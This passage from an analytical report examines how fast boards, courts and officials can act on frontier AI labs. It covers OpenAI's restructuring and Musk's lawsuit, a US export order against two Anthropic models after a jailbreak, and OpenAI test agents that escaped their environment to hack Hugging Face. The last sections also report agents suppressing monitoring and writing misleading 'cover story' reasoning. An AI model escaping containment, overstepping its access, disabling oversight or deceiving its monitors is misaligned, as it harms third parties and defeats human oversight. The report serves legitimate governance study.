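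On safety and security issues, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards and halt the release of a model, even one that passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the corporation, but he can attend all its board meetings and receives the information its directors receive.

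The committee also reviews safety practices during development and has the right to approve the corporation's actions on safety. But neither California's memorandum nor Delaware's summary of its own terms mentions stopping a training run or OpenAI's internal use of a model. The committee might be able to do either under its broader powers. If it can't, its strongest power applies only when a model is nearly ready for the public.

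California also gets at least 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a new mission, the loss of its right to appoint directors, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. A notice that leaves out required information doesn't count as filed, so the 21 days don't start until the notice is complete. The attorney general may hire experts to review the transaction and charge the nonprofit for them. Senior executives have to be available to his office every quarter. Delaware gets advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance.

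These terms should let officials learn of events inside OpenAI sooner. In 2024 Jennings acted on news reports, whereas OpenAI now has to inform both offices itself. Still, 21 days is a short time to examine a deal when examining the last one took a year, and California's memorandum requires notice rather than consent. An attorney general who objected would probably have to persuade a judge within three weeks to stop the deal.

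### What critics thought OpenAI had lost

Not For Private Gain, the campaign behind the open letter, called the result a substantial improvement on the 2024 plan but still contrary to the charity's mission. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares three structures, and the table below summarizes the comparison.

| | Before the restructuring | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
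| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the nonprofit controls | Management as a whole | Nothing beyond a minority shareholder's vote | Safety and security decisions; appointment of directors |
| Where the mission outranks profit | Everywhere | Nowhere | In safety and security decisions |
| Who governs AGI | The nonprofit | The corporation, by default | The corporation, subject to the nonprofit's safety powers |
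| Profits above the investors' cap | Go to the nonprofit | Not mentioned | No cap |
| Nonprofit's share of the company | About 2% | Roughly 9 to 19% | 26%, worth about $130 billion |

They most regretted that, under the new terms, the nonprofit can no longer rely on AGI being excluded from Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. With that exclusion, the nonprofit could in principle have decided never to sell AGI.

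They also doubted that the nonprofit would use the powers it kept. All but one of its directors also sat on the corporation's board, and a director who has approved a product in one role is not well placed to halt it in the other. Other shareholders can remove up to a third of the corporation's directors in any twelve months if two-thirds of the votes support it. The nonprofit also receives extra shares if the company's value grows at least tenfold within 15 years, which gives the people judging whether a release is safe a financial reason to prefer speed.

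Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen went further and called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The board tried once, in November 2023, and failed within five days, which arguably supports him. But his argument concerns the past. The attorneys general now have written terms, which neither state had before, and they can enforce them even if the directors are timid.

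### Musk's lawsuit

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in federal court in Oakland, and he later added Microsoft as a defendant. His main claim was breach of charitable trust. He said he had given the money for a charitable purpose and the defendants had used the charity to enrich themselves. He also claimed unjust enrichment, meaning that the defendants had made gains it would be unfair to let them keep, and accused Microsoft of aiding the breach.

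Musk wanted the defendants to repay their gains to the nonprofit, the judge to remove Altman and Brockman, and the restructuring to be reversed. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* puts the repayment at $150 billion.

Musk came closest to stopping the restructuring in time when he requested a preliminary injunction, which would have frozen OpenAI's structure until the trial. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused it in March 2025. She called it a "toss-up" whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. But she thought an unlawful conversion could do enough harm to justify an early trial on the core issue, and offered one for that autumn. She expected that the whole case would not be ready until 2027 or 2028.

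The trial began in late April 2026, about six months after the restructuring closed. In January, the judge had sent the trust claim to a jury despite finding the evidence unclear, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took under two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers could have ruled differently, but she adopted it immediately and said a "substantial amount of evidence" supported it, according to Michigan Public (2026).

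The jurors never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise. Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits* describes the verdict form. Once the jurors had answered "yes" to whether the time limit barred each of the two main claims, they were to skip all the other questions, including who was liable and whether Musk's own conduct should count against him. Musk complained that he had lost on a "calendar technicality", and it is true that nobody ruled on the merits, either for or against him.

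Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In late July 2026, International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) still described this as a promise, and the only Ninth Circuit appeal it reported was by his company xAI in a separate dispute over trade secrets. His prospects look poor because appeal judges rarely overturn a jury's findings of fact, and Gulf News reports that experts consider the date on which a claim arose to be such a finding.

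### When a legal clock starts

Under the statutes of limitations, Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. He sued in August 2024, so his trust claim had to have arisen no earlier than August 2021 and his enrichment claim no earlier than August 2022. The cut-off for the claim against Microsoft was November 2021, probably because he added the company in an amended complaint three months after the original.

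To tell whether a suit is too late, someone has to decide when the claim arose, which need not be the day of the wrong. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Musk v. Altman ends not with a bang, but a whimper* (2026) explains that in Musk's case the three-year limit ran from when he knew, or with reasonable diligence should have known, that he could sue. If it always ran from the day of the wrong, a defendant could win by hiding the facts for three years.

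Musk testified that he understood what was happening only in 2022, when Microsoft was preparing to invest $10 billion. He reasoned that nobody puts that much into a charity without expecting a return, FindLaw reports. None of the jurors accepted that date. If they had, his trust claim would have been in time, and so would his enrichment claim if the date fell after August.

Jurors don't give reasons, but the timing of events might have persuaded them. In early 2018, Musk proposed taking a majority stake in a for-profit version of OpenAI or merging OpenAI into his car company, Tesla. OpenAI announced its for-profit arm in 2019. The defendants also argued that OpenAI had spent Musk's donations years before the cut-off, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

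Such limits make sense because witnesses forget, and because investors and employees need to know at some point that the company they have joined is lawfully what it appears to be. But the limits work best for wrongs that happen on a particular day, and OpenAI changed over about ten years. The table below shows what a hypothetical donor could have complained of at each stage, assuming that each step was a separate breach and that the donor learned of it immediately.

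| Step | The donor's difficulty at the time | Three-year limit ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| For-profit arm and Microsoft's first $1 billion, 2019 | The nonprofit keeps control and gains funding | 2022 |
| First commercial product, 2020 | OpenAI says it needs revenue to pursue the mission | 2023 |
| Microsoft's $10 billion, early 2023 | Investors' returns still have a cap | Early 2026 |
| Plan to end nonprofit control, December 2024 | It is only a plan, and OpenAI withdraws it | Nothing to sue over |
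| Restructuring, October 2025 | Two attorneys general have agreed not to object | October 2028 |

The donor faces a legal version of Collingridge's dilemma. In 2019 the donor would have had almost no harm to show. Even at the trial in 2026, two law professors testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit arm, and one estimated that it had generated around $200 billion for the nonprofit. By the time the donor can point to the whole change, it is too late to sue over the early steps, and the defendants can argue that the later ones only continue what everybody already knew about.

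A plaintiff who waits to sue may still be in time. Courts sometimes treat each breach in a series as starting its own limitation period, and the parties can agree in writing to suspend the limit while they negotiate. But a lab has little reason to sign such an agreement, and a donor whose last gift was years ago may struggle to show that a recent breach affected him.

The American antitrust case against Meta shows that a suit can come too late even when no deadline has passed. Meta, then called Facebook, bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The Federal Trade Commission examined both deals and let them proceed, then sued in December 2020 to undo them. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled against the commission because it had to prove that Meta currently held a monopoly, and by then Meta was competing with TikTok and YouTube. In 2021 he had dismissed a parallel suit by more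 than 40 states because they had waited too long. The commission could have tried to block the deals or attach conditions before they closed, which is roughly what Jennings and Bonta did with OpenAI.

### Asking first or suing afterwards

Delay helped the attorneys general and hurt Musk. OpenAI wanted to close its restructuring and had money that depended on it, so every month of review put pressure on it to make concessions. Jennings could spend a year on the matter and hire the investment bank Moelis to study the figures without losing anything. Musk's suit took 21 months from filing to verdict, and OpenAI kept raising money, hiring and restructuring throughout.

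The attorneys general could also bargain for a safety committee and a notice period without proving anything to a jury, whereas Musk had to show that a trust existed and that the defendants had breached it. It also helped that the attorneys general were public officials. A private lawsuit depends on who has the right to sue, and in this case that was Musk, who runs a competing AI company. Tong's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that in April 2025 the office declined to join because it did not see how his suit served the public interest.

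However, an outside body can set conditions in advance only on acts that need its consent, such as a charity restructuring its assets. OpenAI needed no attorney general's consent to train a model, release ChatGPT or accept Microsoft's money in 2019. The two attorneys general could bargain over safety in 2025 only because OpenAI happened to want a new corporate form.

Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) reports that Musk's lead lawyer, Marc Toberoff, called the result "a hastily arranged deal" that could not "sanitize" unlawful conduct. "Hastily" seems wrong for a deal that followed a year of review, but he was right that it settled nothing for anyone else. California's memorandum binds only its parties, and the attorney general reserved all his rights. The memorandum may also make it easier for the state to bring a later lawsuit on time. If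 OpenAI fails to give notice of a change of control, the breach would have a clear date, and California would not have to argue about when gradual changes became unlawful.

### What a court could still have undone

If the jury had found for Musk, Gonzalez Rogers would have faced a much harder job than in March 2025, when one order could have kept OpenAI's old structure in place until a trial. By May 2026 she would have had to rebuild that structure around investors who had paid for a different one.

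She could probably still have changed who ran OpenAI and who owned it. Removing Altman and Brockman would have taken only an order, although the events of November 2023 suggest that many employees might have left with them. The $150 billion was about 18% of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation. If the existing shareholders had paid it entirely in shares, the nonprofit's stake would have risen from roughly a quarter of the company to about two-fifths. Courts and accountants know how to carry out such a transfer, though this one would have been enormous.

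Bringing back the cap on returns would have been much harder. Shareholders had invested on the understanding that there was no cap, so a judge would have had to take something from them, though they had done nothing wrong, or let them withdraw money that OpenAI had already committed. Microsoft held 27% of the company. OpenAI had also contracted to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud computing, and Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or the arrival of AGI, whichever came first, according to Fortune (2025). A judge might have cancelled some of those rights for the future, but Microsoft's engineers would still have remembered what they had learned.

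OpenAI had already spent the money on computing and trained its models, and no remedy in the case would have changed what those models could do. At best, a victory for Musk would have changed who decided what OpenAI trained and released next.

At the time of the verdict, OpenAI was planning to list its shares later in 2026. Once pension funds and small savers own them, undoing the restructuring would take value from a great many people who had no part in it, and few judges would be willing to do that.

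## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline, June 2026

In June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter, and the company took its two newest models offline less than five hours later. By comparison, Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI took 21 months to reach a verdict. Lutnick used export controls, the rules under which American companies need a government licence to send sensitive goods or technology abroad. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the law firm knows of no earlier case in which the United States had used them on a particular frontier model. Lutnick withdrew the order after 18 days, before any court had ruled on whether it was lawful.

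### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend their own systems. Fable 5, the public version, had extra safeguards. These included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each conversation and block requests that look dangerous.

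Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets round the safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic promptly, and that on Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

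Accounts of that Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a national security threat, and was given no further details. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

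The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, because American law treats giving them controlled technology as an export to their home country, known as a "deemed export".

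Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, although Lutnick had not told it to stop serving Americans. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Checking identities at login wouldn't have solved the problem because, as Greenberg Traurig points out, companies had built the models into their own tools and automated agents, through which a foreign employee might use them indirectly.

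Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

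### Why it took only a day

Lutnick didn't need a new law, because Congress had passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018. He sent an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence from now on, and so avoided the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Kessler testified that such letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

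Only Anthropic had to act, and it had strong reasons to obey. The letter carried a threat of criminal and civil penalties, and Anthropic had just filed to list its shares after investors valued it at $965 billion. Customers used both models over the internet and never held a copy, so Anthropic could cut off all their access itself.

The lead time began before that day, though. Herrera and Nolan, relaying the Washington Post, report that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch. Anthropic had given an earlier version of Mythos to selected companies in April, and officials had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use the model. Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it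 had quickly cut off one such company when asked, but the longer list damaged officials' trust.

The government had warning signs for weeks and could have intervened more easily before the launch. Anthropic had notified it several times of the planned launch, and a source close to the company told Axios that nobody objected. A source for Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) said the government had even approved the release. If officials had asked for a delay on 8 June, Anthropic would have disappointed far fewer customers and could have fixed the safeguards before anyone depended on the model. An executive order of 2 June allowed the government to see new models up to 30 days before release, but only if their developers volunteered.

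### What the order reached

The table shows what changed at Anthropic during the 18 days.

| | 12 to 26 June | 26 to 30 June |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5 for the public | Offline | Offline |
| Mythos 5 for outside organisations | Offline | Available to those on Lutnick's list |
| Use by Anthropic's foreign employees | Licence needed for both models | Licence needed for Fable 5 only |
| Use by its American employees and permanent residents | No restriction | No restriction |
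| Anthropic's possession of the weights | No restriction | No restriction |
| Training of new models | No restriction | No restriction |
| Anthropic's other models | No restriction | No restriction |

The entries on possession and training are based on the order's scope, which was limited to export and transfer. Neither the quoted passages of the letter nor Anthropic's account of it includes any duty to delete the weights, hand them over or stop training. Anthropic trained a new classifier while the order was in force.

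Within Anthropic, the order affected employees differently depending on their citizenship. Many of the company's foreign-born workers needed the models for their jobs. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, warned that such a control might keep out some of the researchers who could fix the problem. For the order's last four days, foreign employees could use Mythos 5 but still needed a licence for Fable 5, even though Fable 5 was the same model with stronger safeguards.

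Dean Ball, a former adviser in the Trump administration, speculated that people worried about AI might welcome the order because it could slow development (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The order may have slowed Anthropic a little, but only because some of its staff are foreign. If Anthropic had kept both models for its own use and never released them, the order would have taken them away only from those employees. Export controls are therefore a poor way to restrict what a lab does internally.

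They would also have done very little if Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, because nobody can contain a model's distribution once its weights are public, as Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. The new classifier that helped settle the dispute would have been useless too, because anyone who holds the weights can run the model without it. Within hours of publication that Tuesday, it would have been too late to intervene this way, and the letter came three days later.

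### Is using a model over the internet an export?

Lutnick relied on two provisions. One lets Commerce require a licence for technology that might serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. According to Reuters, which saw the letter, this was the danger he cited. But the order also covered citizens of every other country, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that he didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

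The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before. Four House members, two from each party, asked whether Lutnick had followed the interagency and public notice process set out in the same section of the law. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), contained twelve questions, and they requested answers by 26 June. Kessler told Congress in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none.

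A more basic doubt is whether someone who types a question and reads the answer has received an export at all. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code, and a user of Fable 5 sees neither the weights nor the code. As Harvard Law Review explains, Commerce wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology alone doesn't count as a release, and Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

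The government could reply that access to a model leaks technology through distillation, in which someone asks the model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign labs of doing this. Harvard Law Review finds the argument weak because the rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

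Rozenshtein, who finds the government's authority plausible, suggests a better argument. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers might fit that definition if they helped somebody build a tool for cyberattacks. But this argument would justify blocking only the dangerous answers. To block every foreign user from every answer, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters didn't work, and the two sides disagreed about whether they did.

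Export law fits a model's weights best, but customers never receive them. The order's legal basis was therefore strongest for foreign employees who handle the weights and much weaker for the public. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published code as protected speech.

No court ruled on the order. Legion, an American legal software company with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June, claiming that losing Fable 5 had caused it "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. It had dropped the case by 7 July because the order had been lifted, as Sawicki (2026) reports in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. A judge can suspend an order within days,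 but Anthropic, which had the most to lose, chose to comply and negotiate. The next lab to receive such a letter therefore has no precedent to rely on. A power of doubtful legality can still be effective if the company complies before a court rules.

### How serious was the weakness?

On the night of the order, Anthropic called it a misunderstanding. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. By 30 June Anthropic had added that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. But every model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that Lutnick could not have ordered offline, and the much weaker Claude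 Haiku 4.5.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. But David Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

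Although Anthropic ran the comparison itself, it is fairly good evidence that this jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence about what the next jailbreak might give them. Fable's safeguards restricted access to capabilities that lesser models don't have, so officials could reasonably treat a small gap as a warning that somebody might find a bigger one. However, according to some press accounts, the government demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts think no lab can build those yet, and Anthropic argued that such a standard would halt nearly all new releases across the industry.

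The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic, and passes the blocked requests to an older model. It also interrupts harmless programming work more often. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, tested both the old and the new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that the center's researchers found them extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that strong, it is hard to see why the public had to lose the model for 18 days, but Anthropic is the only source for the researchers' view.

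Anthropic also made four commitments:

- It will give the government earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with staff to help test them.
- It will investigate significant jailbreaks quickly and tell the government about them.
- It will set aside staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work with the government and other labs on a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

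Some of this extended the testing that Anthropic had been doing with the government for nearly two years. Anthropic announced no deadlines or penalties, and none of the four limits what it may train or how it may use its models internally. They probably help later corrections mainly by giving officials early access, because officials who test a model before launch can object while a delay would still cause little disruption.

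### A power that can push a lab either way

An official who can act within a day and without giving reasons can make a lab less careful as easily as more careful. Anthropic had experienced something similar a few months earlier. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use the company's models "for any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In early March, by Kahn's account, the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", which barred defence contractors from using its models in their work for the Pentagon. No American business had received that label before.

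The Pentagon punished Anthropic for insisting on a safeguard, and three months later Commerce restricted the company because a safeguard seemed too weak. Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's designation in federal court and was still fighting it in mid-June. Rozenshtein calls the designation "legally dubious".

This history makes the motive for the June order hard to judge. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities, although one official told Axios that none of them yet surpassed Mythos. If the government had published its reasons, the motive would have been easier to judge, and other labs would have known what to fix.

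The order still seems to have influenced other labs. Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI did so on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly lifted the restrictions on Mythos 5, but objected that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. OpenAI may have had its own reasons to agree. But a person familiar with the June order described it to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime", and Kessler then told Congress in July that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process.

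Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) observe in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that both restrictions ended within weeks through informal negotiation. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary rules. The instability matters most for correcting a lab's course, because officials may trade away a restriction in private while the danger remains. An administration that likes a lab, or wants a favour from it, can also decline to act.

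Anthropic itself supports letting the government block unsafe releases, but under a statute with clear standards. Passing a statute takes far longer than writing a letter, but Congress could write one that lets officials halt a release immediately. The halt could lapse after, say, two weeks unless officials had published their reasons and an independent tester had confirmed the danger. Lutnick's order lasted more than two weeks, and he lifted it without publishing the evidence for it.

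## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face: who knew what, and when

Howard Lutnick could act against Anthropic's models within days of their release because Amazon had found a jailbreak and told officials about it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, whose website developers use to share AI models and datasets. Agents are AI models that carry out tasks by themselves, using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI took a week to realise that the intruders were its own agents.

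A board or regulator can't respond to an event it hasn't heard of. The detection lag is the time between an event inside a lab and when someone who can act on it finds out. This lag adds to the lead time of every intervention.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had switched off some safeguards and tried to seal the test environment off from the internet, but the agents got out. Hugging Face believes they were trying to get the test answers, and says they accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company used only internally.

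### Six weeks of warnings

The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew at the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission and leave messages for each other | One team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the cyberattack tests; they advise that there is no need to stop | On-call staff |
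| 5 July | A second alert shows that agents have taken over an internal system; OpenAI takes it offline | Incident responders |
| 7 July | The tests resume | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Apparently nobody at OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had an intruder | The public, but not who did it |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the intrusion to its own agents | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
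| 21 July | OpenAI announces its responsibility | The public |

OpenAI detected the intrusion seven days after it ended and 55 days after 26 May, when its employees first saw agents behaving this way.

For much of that time, the difficulty was judgment more than detection. On 27 June, two weeks before Hugging Face was attacked, the on-call staff had traced the alert to the right tests. Stopping a test takes hours at most, but they advised against it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of them could have led it to respond earlier.

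The June decision is understandable, because a test of hacking skill will set off security alerts, and the staff had no sign that the agents had harmed anyone outside. Restarting the tests on 7 July is harder to defend, because responders had found two days earlier that agents controlled an internal system. OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about and reported the flaw to the software's supplier. But the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know that the agents had been exchanging messages, or why it mattered, even though one team had seen this in May and the on-call staff in June.

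OpenAI then learned, almost by accident, that its own agents were the intruders. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. Two days later, a separate alert led OpenAI staff to files that the agents had stored elsewhere, which contained Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because an attacker had stolen them. Willison (2026) highlights this detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face's records contained the name of an OpenAI server, so it might eventually have identified the intruder without hearing from OpenAI.

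Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, checked part of this account. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. They could therefore describe how the agents behaved during the attack, but they did not examine the decisions of May, June and early July, for which the public has to rely on OpenAI.

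METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. It estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, a forum post about the report, wanted labs to give investigators the access that America's transport safety board gets after a plane crash. The reader suggested that, when an incident is serious enough, the law should compel labs that won't do so voluntarily.

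### How long other incidents stayed hidden

The table compares the attack on Hugging Face with other 2026 incidents in which a lab's models reached systems they weren't supposed to. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme.

| Incident | When it happened | When outsiders learned of it | Lag | Who found out first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Attack: 16 July. Culprit: 21 July | 3 to 5 days for the attack, 8 to 10 for the culprit | Hugging Face |
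| OpenAI agent reaches a Medicare portal | 18 June | 10 September, when the Australian government heard | 84 days | Apparently OpenAI |
| Anthropic's models breach outside systems during tests | From April | 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest | Apparently Anthropic |
| Google's models do something similar | From May | September | 3 to 5 months for the earliest | Unclear |
| OpenAI research model reaches a public chatbot | 20 September | 25 September | 5 days | OpenAI |

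Hugging Face noticed the attack quickly, probably because it involved hundreds of agents and lasted more than two days. A single agent visiting a government website gives the site's owner much less to notice.

The labs seem to have found most of the older incidents by searching their records after July. OpenAI has been reviewing its agents' past activity since then and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a wave of admissions after the Hugging Face breach, including the one about the Australian site. If Hugging Face had not caught its intruder, some of the incidents from April, May and June might still be secret. The table also makes lags look shorter than they are, because it includes only incidents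 that somebody found.

No law obviously required any of these disclosures. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires labs to report critical safety incidents, but it defines them narrowly, mostly by death, injury or catastrophic harm. The reporting deadline also starts only when the lab discovers the incident, so it would not shorten any delay before the lab notices. Data-breach laws usually require whoever held the data to give notice, so if anyone had that duty in July, it was more likely Hugging Face than OpenAI.

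### Models that stay inside the lab

Internal deployment is a lab's use of its own models inside the company, whether or not it releases them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) places it between research, where the company trains and tests models in sealed-off environments, and public release. At this stage, OpenAI's employees use a model for practical work and can give it access to company code, internal messages and more of the internet, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

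In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for deception, argued that outsiders pay too little attention to the period before release, when only the lab has its best model. The lab may get the most value from that model by using it to speed up AI research, which doesn't require releasing it. If the research does speed up, the lab's internal models pull further ahead of its public ones, while most outside scrutiny still begins at release. A model with aims of its own might then influence how the lab trains later models, or a few people might gain enormous power, before anyone outside the lab knew there was a reason to intervene.

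The attack on Hugging Face supports the argument that release is too late to start scrutinizing a model. Only a few OpenAI employees used the model mainly responsible, and the company never meant to release it. The foundation's safety committee can halt a release, and an export order can cut off foreign customers, but this model had no release date and no customers. In OpenAI's terms, it hadn't reached internal deployment either, because the agents were still in the research stage. The danger can therefore begin earlier than Apollo's argument suggests.

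But the attack was unusually easy to detect because it had a victim who noticed and complained. If a model quietly did bad work on the training of its successor, nobody outside would notice. Given Apollo's argument, a case that California's attorney general cites in a lawsuit against OpenAI is more worrying. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Outsiders know about this only because OpenAI published it.

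One of the three investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the July attack a major warning shot that might be the last. This is more plausible if it means later models will be better at avoiding notice. It seems too pessimistic if it means no more incidents will come to light, since several already have.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, gives some evidence for that. Her Axios article draws on more than two dozen sources, some of whom said that the most advanced internal models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading "cover story" reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them. Labs rely heavily on reading a model's reasoning to catch misbehaviour, so if the sources are right, the labs will also take longer to detect it.

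Mills also reports a debate inside both companies about whether to stop releasing their best models and use them only internally. That would protect the public from misuse by customers, but it would leave outsiders with fewer ways to intervene, because many of their powers apply to releases. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said the company's responsibility starts in training. After the article appeared, Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until next year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

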